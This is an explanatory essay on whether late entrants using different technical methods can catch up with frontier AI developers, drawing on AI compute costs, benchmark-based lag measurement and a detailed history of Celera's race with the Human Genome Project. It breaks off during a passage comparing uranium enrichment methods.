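# Can late entrants using a different technical approach catch up with frontier AI developers?

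## What counts as catching up by a different technical route?

SPRIND (2026), the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, announced in July that it had chosen ten European teams for a €125 million competition to build AI laboratories that can compete with the American and Chinese leaders. Each team had to propose a method that promised a tenfold improvement in something essential, such as the data or energy a system needs. Private investors have put larger sums into similar efforts, including more than $1 billion into AMI Labs in Paris. According to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*, AMI Labs wants to build models of the physical world because its founders think language models are inadequate for the task.

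A frontier developer is a company or laboratory whose best model is among the most capable in the world at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind today. A late entrant is a project that starts after others have built a clear lead, and its route is the technical method it uses to try to catch up. Whether a late entrant can catch up by a different route depends a good deal on what "different" and "catch up" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

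### How developers make a frontier model

Today's leading language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. The adjustable strengths of these connections are the model's weights. Nearly all of these models use a design called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, calculates which other words in the input matter most for each word being processed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes building such a model as a series of stages, and two of these have the most influence on what the finished model can do.

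In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, often with images and audio, and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. The network learns as much grammar or chemistry as helps it predict, without anyone programming them in. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

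Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour answers that score well. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers also use reinforcement learning with automatic checks to produce "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power per query. The leaders' route is to train a large transformer to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

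Frontier training costs so much mainly because the recipe keeps giving better results with scale, so every developer has a reason to spend more than last time. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP into money by dividing by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at a quarter of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour. A run the size of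 Grok 4's then needs about 560 million chip-hours, or 200,000 chips for nearly four months, and costs about $1.1 billion.

The training run that produces the released model is the smaller part of the cost. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% to final training runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public, they find 22.6% (MiniMax, out of $141 million) and 12.3% (Z.ai, out of $216 million). The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. The rest of the compute spending goes to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, models that are never released, and what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", in which a developer tries out a recipe before committing to it at full size. Research staff are another large expense,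 which Epoch AI estimated in an older study at 29–49% of the total cost of developing frontier models.

Those 2024 sums already look small beside spending in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and internal use. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for all of 2026, including the cost of serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

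Much of the cost of frontier development goes to finding out what works, and not all latecomers can avoid that cost. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could skip much of the search and reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. That saving is available only to a competitor who wants the same result by the same method. A laboratory with a new method has to pay for its own search, including failed attempts that no earlier developer has ruled out.

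### How far a newcomer departs from the recipe

A same-route follower uses the same technical approach as the leaders, usually with less money or computing power. It reads their papers, hires their former employees, and treats their finished products as proof of what can be done. Often it also trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several laboratories had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1, some with several times less training compute.

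DeepSeek, a Chinese company, kept the standard approach to building language models but changed parts of it. As a transformer writes, it stores a set of numbers for every word so far, so that attention can refer back to them. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses those numbers into a much shorter list, which reduces the memory needed to process long texts. DeepSeek also made a well-known change to reinforcement learning. A common method trains a second network alongside the model to estimate how well an answer should score. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation removes that network. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is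 0.25 below. These differences, rescaled by how spread out the rewards are, determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. The resulting model is still a transformer trained on text and then by reinforcement learning, and most of what the field knew about such models still applied to it.

Other laboratories, including AMI Labs, want to replace the transformer, text prediction as the training objective, or both. SPRIND tried to admit only such entrants. Its call for applications, *The vision* (2026), asked for new architectures and training methods and excluded incremental optimisation of existing architectures.

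This rule is hard to apply because the difference between changing parts and replacing the core is a matter of degree. One of SPRIND's own finalists, for example, aims to make large language models far more efficient by using a model trained on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text. That could count as a new core or as a new tool for the old one. A workable test is how much of the leaders' accumulated experience (their data, failed experiments, software and staff habits) would still help on the new route. DeepSeek could use nearly all of it, while a team teaching a robot to anticipate what happens when it pushes a cup could use some, mainly the chips and the general skill of training large networks. The further a project departs from the leaders' approach, the less it can use from them and the less their head start matters.

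### Three meanings of catching up

Jano Costard, who heads SPRIND's competitions, justified the rule by arguing that whoever copies what the leaders did five years ago ends up five years behind. Those five years are the lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Catching up could mean that the follower equals the leader's capability at one date, that it progresses at the leader's rate while the lag stays constant, or that the lag shrinks. In the invented figures below, the leader gains 10 points of capability a year and two followers start 10 points behind.

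| Year | Leader | Follower gaining 10 a year | Its lag (months) | Follower gaining 12 a year | Its lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 12 | 90 | 12 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 12 | 102 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 12 | 114 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 130 | 120 | 12 | 126 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 140 | 130 | 12 | 138 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 150 | 140 | 12 | 150 | 0 |

If a follower starts 10 points behind the leader and both gain 10 points a year, the follower stays twelve months behind. Its backers can truthfully announce each year that it has reached last year's frontier, but it never catches up. The time to parity is the gap divided by the difference in pace, so a follower gaining 12 points a year would catch up in 10 ÷ (12 − 10) = 5 years.

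A new method can help a slower follower catch up in two ways. It may give a single jump, say of 10 points, that brings the follower level at once. Whether the follower stays level then depends on the two rates of progress, and if the leader adopts the same method, the old gap reopens. Or the method may speed up the follower's progress for years, which is worth far more but is much harder to show in advance. Leapfrogging means using a new method to pass the leader without first repeating the leader's steps. It requires at least the single jump, and keeping the lead afterwards requires either sustained faster progress or a leader who is slow to respond.

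Matching the leader on a single date is also the easiest of these to claim by mistake. Developers release models at intervals, so a follower that releases one just before the leader's next model can look like an equal for a few weeks.

### How to measure a lag, and what the measurements miss

The simplest way to measure the lag is to record when leaders and followers each first pass a given score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. For any score that o1-preview was the first leading model to reach and R1 was the first follower to reach, the lag was a little over four months. An average of these lags leaves out scores that only the leader has reached, however long ago it reached them.

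A single benchmark can measure ability precisely only over a narrow range. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty separate models well only near that difficulty, while a thousand questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range but give noisy results because there are few at each level. Researchers have therefore tried to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method.

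The idea resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who took different exams. The method uses a record of who got which question right to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question is rated harder if only able people get it right, and that rating in turn affects the estimates of their ability. If the exams overlap enough, only one set of values fits the record well once someone has fixed a zero and a unit for the scale.

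Ho and colleagues do the same with AI models for people and whole benchmarks for questions, since results for individual questions are often unavailable. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. When C equals D the model scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it 88%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, stands at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, and lists only models with at least four benchmark results. One then reads off when each side passed a given value. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average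 since 2023.

Figures like that are less precise than they look. In the same data, DeepSeek-V3.2 has an index value of 144.6, with a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. The pace of frontier progress that Ho and colleagues measured converts to about 13 points a year on this scale, so the interval alone covers more than five months of progress.

A single overall score also combines many skills, so which model leads can depend on the skill being measured. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167).

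*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a deeper criticism by comparing the index to IQ. It argues that the size of a step on the scale depends on the assumptions of the model behind the index, so a ten-point gap at one level need not equal a ten-point gap at another. I think this weakens some uses of the index more than others.

Stretching or squeezing the scale does not change when anyone passed a given level, so the objection applies to a gap measured in points but not to a lag measured in months.

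A follower's capability gap can also grow while its lag in time stays the same. Ho and colleagues found signs that the rate of frontier progress roughly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale, though their detection method often raises false alarms. If they are right, a follower that stayed seven months behind went from about 0.2 units behind to about 0.4.

Public benchmarks tend to make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. The questions circulate online and can end up in training data, and a developer short of compute can concentrate on the kinds of task in the best-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others, in which case the index understates their lag. Distillation can have a similar effect. When DeepSeek distilled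 R1 into a model with 7 billion weights, the small model scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 49.1% against 71.5%. The two models look nearly equal on the mathematics scores alone, partly because R1 was already close to the maximum.

Unreleased models also hide part of the lead. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a follower finishes an equal one in September and releases it at once. The release dates show a three-month lag, but the follower is actually eight months behind. Bengio and colleagues mention a real case, an experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems while still unreleased. Epoch AI adds that leaders could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which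 would also deprive followers of outputs to distil.

The index may be unable to measure a laboratory that has replaced the core. A system that predicts how objects move cannot take a law exam, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field. Many of the new laboratories also have little to test. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 laboratories founded over two years, fewer than 35% of which had released a commercial product. Until such a laboratory's method works on tasks that the leaders' models also attempt, its lag is unknown and not necessarily large.

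## How did Celera match the Human Genome Project after starting eight years later?

Celera Genomics, a biology company, is the best-known example of a late entrant catching up by using a different technical approach. A human genome consists of about 3 billion bases, the chemical units written as A, C, G and T, and sequencing it means working out their order. The Human Genome Project, an international consortium of publicly funded laboratories, began this work in 1990, planning to take fifteen years and spend about $3 billion. Celera started in May 1998 with about $300 million from Perkin-Elmer, a maker of laboratory instruments, and promised to finish in three years. On 26 June 2000 both groups announced at the White House that they each had a draft, and in February 2001 they published their papers in the same week.

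The tie was partly political. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* describes White House pressure on the two sides to settle their differences as a presidential election approached. Still, both had a usable draft, and Celera had produced its draft in two years, compared with ten for the consortium. The scientists involved later argued about how much of that speed came from Celera's method and how much from the consortium's data, which Celera had downloaded and used.

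### Shotgun sequencing and its arithmetic

Sequencing machines in the 1990s could read at most several hundred bases in a row, so both projects used shotgun sequencing, which Frederick Sanger and others developed around 1980. Laboratory staff break many copies of the same DNA at random places, read the fragments, and have a computer join those whose ends match. If one fragment reads ATTGCCA and another GCCATTG, the shared GCCA suggests that the original ran ATTGCCATTG. Real programs require an overlap of about 40 bases. Biologists call each joined stretch a contig.

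Because the breaks fall at random, some places get many reads and others get none. Eric Lander and Michael Waterman worked out in 1988 how many reads a project needs. Suppose it makes N reads of length L from a genome of G bases. The coverage, or the average number of times it reads each base, is

c = NL/G.

A read of length L covers a given base in a genome of length G with probability L/G, so all N reads miss that base with probability (1 − L/G)^N. This is very nearly e^−c, where c = NL/G is the average number of reads covering each base. For a genome of 3 billion bases, reads of 500 bases and c = 5, the project needs 5 × 3 billion ÷ 500 = 30 million reads. The share left unread is e^−5, or about 0.7%, which is about 20 million bases.

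Those missing bases are scattered across many small gaps. The expected number of contigs is about N × e^−c, or 200,000 here. It rises to 300,000 if two reads must share 40 bases before the program joins them, because c in the exponent becomes c(1 − 40/L). Doubling the reads to 60 million would leave only about 0.005% of the genome unread and cut the number of contigs from 300,000 to about 6,000. On this arithmetic alone, enough machines could sequence a genome of any size.

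The formulas assume, however, that the computer always correctly identifies which fragments overlap. About half of the human genome consists of sequences that occur many times. One is about 300 bases long and has more than a million copies, and another is 6,000 bases long. A 500-base read from the middle of the longer one matches reads from hundreds of thousands of other places, and a program that accepts the match may join sequences from two different chromosomes. Reading errors make this worse because the program has to allow a few mismatches between fragments that belong together, which also makes it overlook the small differences between copies of a repeated sequence.

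### Clone by clone, or all at once

The consortium dealt with repeats by dividing the genome into portions before reading it. Its laboratories broke the DNA into pieces of about 170,000 bases and put each piece into a bacterium, which copied it while multiplying. Biologists call a piece kept in this way a clone. To find out where the clones belonged, staff cut each one with an enzyme and compared the lengths of the fragments, because overlapping clones share some fragment lengths. They also checked which known landmarks each clone contained. They used the resulting map to pick clones that overlapped just enough to cover each chromosome, and then shotgun-sequenced each clone separately. At fivefold coverage a single clone takes about 1,700 reads, and a repeat can cause confusion only if that clone holds two copies of it. Finally, staff closed the remaining gaps one by one with targeted sequencing,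 a stage called finishing.

Celera left out the map and shotgunned the whole genome at once. To cope with repeats, it used paired reads, sorting fragments into lengths of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases and reading about 500 bases from both ends of each. If one end of a 10,000-base fragment lies in a unique stretch and the other lies inside a repeat, the program can place the second read about 10,000 bases from the first and ignore the other copies of the repeat. Pairs also bridge gaps. When the two reads of a pair fall in different contigs, the program can work out the order of the contigs, their direction and roughly how far apart they are. A chain of contigs linked in this way is called a scaffold. Celera's reads covered the genome about five times, but the fragments between the paired ends spanned it 39 times, so almost every gap had a pair to bridge it.

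James Weber and Eugene Myers had proposed this approach for the human genome in 1997, and Philip Green, a genome scientist at the University of Washington, had argued against it in the same journal. The consortium sided with Green. Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), who all ran large laboratories in the consortium, later explained its reasons in *On the sequencing of the human genome*. Nobody doubted that a whole-genome shotgun would produce a lot of sequence data, but the consortium feared that turning the data into a finished sequence would cost far more. It also saw little to save, since building the map and preparing the clones accounted for only about a tenth of the cost of sequencing.

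Map-making accounted for a tenth of the cost, so skipping it could not make Celera's project ten times cheaper. A late entrant that skipped it could save the years it took and much of the effort of coordinating many laboratories, but still had to pay for nearly all of the DNA reading.

### What Celera could buy and what it could download

That reading capacity went on sale in 1998, when Applied Biosystems, which had the same parent company as Celera, released the ABI PRISM 3700. This sequencer ran for long periods with little human attention. According to Weitzman's *The Celera paper*, Celera's 300 machines produced 175,000 reads a day and generated 14.8 billion bases in nine months. Applied Biosystems sold the same machine to the public laboratories, but Celera had the advantage of running hundreds of them in one place, under one management, on one task.

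Celera could also test its method cheaply before using it on the human genome. J. Craig Venter, its president, and Hamilton Smith had used whole-genome shotgun sequencing in 1995 on a bacterium with fewer than 2 million bases. Celera then tried it on the fruit fly with the publicly funded fly project and published the result in 2000. This trial tested the new assembly software and cost a small fraction of what sequencing the human genome would, because the gene-bearing part of the fly's genome has about 120 million bases, roughly 4% of the human total.

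The trial left out much of what made the human genome hard, though, because repeats make up only about 3% of that part of the fly's genome. The two sides also disagreed about the result. When the 2001 papers appeared, the Sanger Institute, the British public laboratory, put out *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain*, which said that the fly assembly had many problems that only map-based finishing was resolving. Celera's scientists later reported that the finished fly sequence had confirmed that their assembly was highly accurate.

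Celera's third resource was the consortium's own sequence data, which was free. The consortium's leaders had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 to publish new sequence daily, before writing any paper about it. *The Bermuda Triangle* traces the practice to the laboratories of John Sulston and Robert Waterston, which had used it while sequencing the genome of a small worm. In a proposal for pilot work on human DNA, the two promised to post every contig longer than 1,000 bases as soon as they had checked it. The rule helped the laboratories avoid duplicating each other's work, and it gave any competitor the leader's output a day after the leader had it. Distillation in AI similarly borrows from the leader, though usually without the leader's consent.

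Celera could build on everything the consortium produced, but the consortium could not use Celera's data in return. Celera planned to release data every three months and to sell access to its database. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts that when the consortium objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". The Sanger Institute pointed out that the consortium could not have used the data even when they were available, because it would have had to promise not to pass them on.

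Borrowing public data probably saved Celera several months. Venter's 1998 forecasts assumed tenfold coverage, but Celera stopped at 5.1-fold. Making up the difference would have required about 26 million more reads, which would have taken five months with every machine at its full rate, or about nine months at Celera's actual pace. Without the public data, Celera would probably have had its draft between late 2000 and the spring of 2001, too late for the White House ceremony but within its original three-year schedule.

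### The consortium sped up without changing route

Celera's announcement embarrassed the consortium and gave it an argument for more money. The consortium's scientists first said Celera would produce at best a rough draft full of holes. Within months, as Smaglik reported in *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, they announced plans for a working draft by the end of 2001, about when Celera was due to finish. They also moved the deadline for the complete sequence from 2005 to 2003. The Scientist's *let the debate begin* describes governments and the Wellcome Trust, the British medical charity, moving funds into the race as private investors backed Celera.

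The consortium needed tighter coordination as well as money, because it had grown up as a loose federation. In the mid-1990s the American agency in charge was still funding pilot projects, which were to cover about 3% of the genome before the work expanded to more laboratories. Each group chose its own region and the clones for it. The heads of the five largest centres, Elbert Branscomb, Richard Gibbs, Lander, Sulston and Waterston, now agreed to put the draft first and aim for the spring of 2000. Their centres did most of the remaining work. A central system for choosing, tracking and distributing clones replaced regional selection. This put a heavy load on the mapping team at Washington University in St. Louis, which had not expected to finish its map of the whole genome so soon.

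At a meeting in May 2000, the consortium reported that it had drafted 85% of the genome, up from a few per cent when Celera started (Strivens, 2000, *Life Will Never Be the Same*). It had kept the old method but multiplied its speed by buying the new machines, spending more and concentrating the work.

This also makes the eight-year head start look smaller. The consortium had spent most of those years making maps, sequencing smaller genomes and making sequencing cheaper, and had sequenced very little human DNA. In 1998 both sides still had nearly all of the human genome to sequence, and both could buy the machines to do it. If the consortium had already sequenced half the genome, Celera would have had far less time to catch up.

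California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams* reported that Donald Kennedy, then the editor of *Science*, had no doubt that the contest brought the genome sooner. Green disagreed that the competition had been good for the project. He told Maher, in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, that Celera's claims should not stand uncorrected in the literature, and in his own 2002 commentary he warned that competition encourages shortcuts that may harm the final result. The consortium had indeed temporarily given up its plan to move slowly towards a highly accurate sequence, but it finished that sequence in April 2003, two years ahead of the 2005 target, so the shortcut seems to have done little lasting damage.

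### Did the method work without the public data?

The argument depends on how Celera used the data it had downloaded. Celera published two assemblies in a 2001 paper. For the first, which it called a whole-genome assembly, it cut the consortium's contigs electronically into 16 million pieces of 550 bases, each overlapping the next by half, and assembled these together with its own 27 million reads. For the second, a compartmentalised assembly, it sorted its reads onto the consortium's clones and assembled each region separately. The paper did not include an assembly of Celera's reads alone, and its biological findings were all based on the compartmentalised version.

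Celera's share of the data depends on how one counts the consortium's contribution. Celera's reads covered the genome 5.1 times and the consortium's original reads covered it 7.5 times, which puts Celera's share at 40%. Celera instead counted the cut-up pieces of the consortium's data, which covered the genome 2.9 times, and this put its own share at 64%.

Waterston and colleagues thought the second count was badly misleading. Real reads fall at random and leave gaps, but Celera's evenly spaced pieces left none, so they could preserve the consortium's finished assembly. To test this, the three researchers cut up the known sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way and ran the pieces through an assembly program, which put the sequence back together almost completely. Random reads at the same twofold coverage produced tiny contigs, and even fivefold random coverage did far worse than the evenly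 spaced pieces.

Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (2002) that this test was unrealistically easy. It used finished, error-free sequence from chromosome 22, which is about 1% of the genome, so it had only about a hundredth of the copies of each repeat. Most of the consortium's data in 2000 was unordered contigs of 6,000 to 8,000 bases with errors near their ends. A program working on such data has to accept imperfect matches, and Celera's accepted any overlap at least 94% identical. Myers and colleagues repeated the experiment under progressively harder conditions. The table gives the results as a contig length, with half of the assembled sequence in contigs at least that long.

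| Test | Run by | Half of the sequence in contigs of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22, evenly spaced pieces | Waterston and colleagues | 421,000 bases |
| Chromosome 22, random reads, fivefold | Waterston and colleagues | 11,000 |
| Chromosome 22, evenly spaced pieces, exact matches only | Myers and colleagues | 2,488,500 |
| The same, matches of 94% accepted | Myers and colleagues | 256,000 |
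| The same, mixed with pieces from the rest of the genome | Myers and colleagues | 20,400 |
| All the consortium's data, cut into pieces | Myers and colleagues | 6,800 |

The last row is strong evidence that the pieces did not simply reassemble into the original contigs. Celera cut up 677,708 public contigs, and its program could only join the pieces back into about 2.1 million. The consortium's contigs were also mostly unordered originally, so their long-range order in Celera's assembly must have come largely from Celera's paired reads. Half of Celera's published sequence lay in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million bases, compared with 0.27 million for the consortium's.

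However, the reply does not answer the complaint that Celera had never tested its method alone. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither assembly was a completely "pure" application of whole-genome sequencing. Celera also needed the consortium's maps to place its scaffolds on the chromosomes. The whole-genome assembly consisted of nearly 119,000 scaffolds, far too many to place using the available landmarks. Those longer than 30,000 bases were few enough to place, but they held only about 80% of the gene-bearing part of the genome.

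Waterston and colleagues never ruled out using a whole-genome shotgun on a mammal, and they expected the method to become useful with better software. The Sanger Institute had been more critical a year earlier, concluding that the pure method had failed for the human genome.

Both sides kept their positions in a second exchange. Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2003) repeated in *More on the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had reported only joint assemblies. Adams, Sutton and colleagues (2003) denied in *The independence of our genome assemblies* that Celera had merely refined the consortium's work.

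### The test that Celera had left out

By then Celera had already run the missing test, reassembling the human genome in December 2001 almost entirely from its own reads. The only outside data were 104,000 pairs of reads that public laboratories had made from the ends of clones, less than 1% of all the pairs it used. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, 2004) compared the result with the reference sequence that the consortium had since completed. The right-hand column below shows the share of matching sequence that was in the correct order and direction across the whole genome.

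| Assembly | Data | Half of the sequence in contigs of at least | Half in scaffolds of at least | In correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celera whole-genome, November 2000 | Both sides | 53,000 bases | 3.6 million bases | 79.9% |
| Celera compartmentalised, January 2001 | Both sides | 98,000 | 3.0 million | 78.7% |
| Consortium draft, December 2000 | Consortium | 110,000 | 0.3 million | 72.7% |
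| Celera whole-genome, December 2001 | Celera, plus clone ends | 23,000 | 29.1 million | 96.0% |

The contigs in the last assembly are short, and their number is close to what the Lander-Waterman formula predicts. For 27 million reads at 5.3-fold coverage, the slightly higher figure Istrail and colleagues give for the same data, the formula predicts about 200,000 contigs, and Celera got 211,493. The scaffolds, however, are very long, and 330 of them hold 99% of the assembly. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who had doubted the method, forecast in 1999 that it would leave more than 100,000 separate components, too many to place on the chromosomes. The first whole-genome assembly had 119,000 scaffolds, consistent with his forecast. Thirteen months later Celera had fewer than 5,000 scaffolds, from its own reads and without the consortium's contigs.

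Celera's assembly was still weakest on large duplications. Its contigs rebuilt 92.7% of the reference sequence, and routine sequencing could have closed the gaps that held nearly half of the missing sequence. But about half of the 170 million bases that fell entirely outside the matching scaffolds involved long stretches that occur elsewhere in the genome in nearly identical form. The consortium's clone-based method handled these duplications better, as Green and others had expected.

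Most of the researchers had worked at Celera, so they had a stake in the result, but they measured their work against their rival's reference sequence. Their result is good evidence that Celera's reads were enough for a well-ordered draft. It is weaker evidence of what Celera could do in June 2000, because the company improved its software after that, partly by sequencing the mouse. This suggests that the method could produce a good draft with almost no public data about eighteen months after the White House announcement, and that the public data let Celera claim a draft before its software could produce a good one unaided.

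Scientists later favoured Celera's method, the whole-genome shotgun, for draft genomes. In 2004, Istrail and colleagues called it the prevailing approach and listed the mosquito, pufferfish, mouse and dog among the large genomes sequenced with it. The public laboratories themselves used it for the mouse, in combination with a clone map. In 2007, Green, who had opposed the method for humans, discussed in *2× genomes* a cat genome that a team had sequenced this way at only about twofold coverage. That same year, Levy, Sutton and colleagues published Venter's own genome in *The Diploid Genome Sequence of an Individual Human*, having assembled it with a version of Celera's program.

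The clone-based approach was the better way to finish the human genome at the time, but the last gaps could not be closed until sequencing machines improved. Nurk, Koren and colleagues, including Myers, closed them in *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022), using reads of tens of thousands of bases or more, which were long enough to cross most repeats.

### Celera caught up technically and lost its market

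Celera planned to make money by selling subscriptions to its database. This would work only if customers had no free alternative that was nearly as good, but the consortium released its sequence for free every night. In 2002, *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* still described two human genomes that researchers could consult, one free and one for sale. Celera's had better long-range order, but that advantage shrank as the consortium finished more chromosomes.

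Venter left in January 2002, and the company turned to drug development. Its scientists put its human assemblies in the public database that held the consortium's, and in 2005 Celera closed its subscription business. Quest Diagnostics, an American medical testing company, bought what remained in 2011. An entrant can therefore match the leader's capability and still fail commercially, particularly if the leader does not need to charge. Celera's investors were poorly placed to benefit when most of the field later adopted its method.

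### Five conditions for catching up

Celera's success suggests five conditions that help a late entrant on a different route, and it met some much better than others.

For a late entrant to catch up using a different method, the leader's experience should be of little use with that method. Otherwise, the entrant starts far behind there too. Celera met this condition only partly. It could do without most of the consortium's map-making, but both methods required running sequencers well, which the consortium knew a great deal about. If the consortium had switched methods in 1998, most of its skill would have carried over.

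The second condition is that the entrant can buy or borrow what it needs, and Celera was very well placed to do so. It got its machines from a sister company, its capital from investors, and more than half of the original read coverage behind its published draft from its rival, the Human Genome Project. Without these resources, the weakness of the first condition would have mattered much more.

It helps if a late entrant can show cheaply that its method works. Sequencing the bacterium and the fly showed that Celera's method worked, but not that it could handle repeated DNA sequences, which was the main point in dispute. Investors had to accept that part of the risk without a test.

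The fourth condition is that the leader is slow to adopt the new method. Petsko (2001), in *The slide rule and the calculator*, blamed the consortium for this. He compared it to slide rule makers who did not see that their real business was calculation, and he thought it should have stepped aside or joined forces with Celera. His claim that Celera had not really needed the public data went beyond the evidence available in early 2001. He was mostly right about the method, since the public laboratories adopted it for other species only after the human drafts were done. But the consortium responded to Celera within months by speeding up its old method, which was enough to turn a likely defeat into a tie.

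Finally, a late entrant can catch up only if the goal stays fixed long enough to reach. The human genome was a fixed target, and the consortium made its first goal easier to reach by aiming for a rough draft. Celera completed its draft at the same time as the consortium and then stopped, while the consortium went on to produce the finished sequence.

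## What happened to other late starters who chose a different method?

Celera caught up with a leader that had started eight years earlier, but one case is not enough to show how often that happens. Four other late entrants tried a new method, with very different results. For comparison, the table also includes the Soviet atomic bomb project, which copied the leader.

| Entrant | Leader | How late | What differed | Who paid | Outcome |
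|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet and European centrifuge builders | United States | About 17 years | Spinning uranium gas instead of pumping it through barriers | Mainly governments | Replaced the leader's process worldwide |
| Soviet bomb project | United States | 4 years | Very little | Soviet government | Matched the leader, then improved the design |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | American computer makers | Decades | Logic programming on special parallel machines | Japanese government | Working machines that found no market |
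| AlexNet | Established computer vision groups | Entered the third year of an annual contest | Image features learned by a neural network, not designed by hand | Academic research funds | Won easily, and rivals adopted the method within two years |
| OpenAI | Google and DeepMind | Founded 5 years after DeepMind | Scaling up text prediction | Donors, then Microsoft | Took the lead, then Google drew level |

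### The gas centrifuge against gaseous diffusion

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the variety that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5% uranium-235, and bombs need about 90%. The two varieties react identically with other chemicals, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight. It first converts the uranium into a gas whose molecules are about 1% lighter when they contain uranium-235.

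Gaseous diffusion, which the United States used at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, pumps this gas through a porous barrier. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so slightly more of them get through. A centrifuge instead spins the gas in a cylinder at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. One pass enriches the uranium only slightly with either method, so plants connect many stages in a row, each further enriching the output of the one before.

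The number of stages depends on the separation factor, α. This is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched gas leaving a stage, divided by the same ratio in its waste. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, put α at no more than 1.004 for diffusion and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges. In the standard arrangement each stage multiplies the ratio by the square root of α, so going from a ratio R₀ to a ratio R₁ takes

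n = 2 ln(R₁/R₀) / ln α

stages. Turning natural uranium into bomb material raises the ratio about 1,280-fold. This takes about 35 stages with α = 1.5 and about 3,600 with α = 1.004.

Each diffusion stage has to compress the gas again, which uses a lot of electricity. The industry measures a plant's output in separative work units, which express how much separation it has done, regardless of the process. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit for diffusion and 50 for modern centrifuges. A large reactor needs about 140,000 units a year for its fuel. Diffusion would use 350 million kilowatt-hours to supply them, about 4% of what the reactor could generate in that year, while centrifuges would use 7 million.

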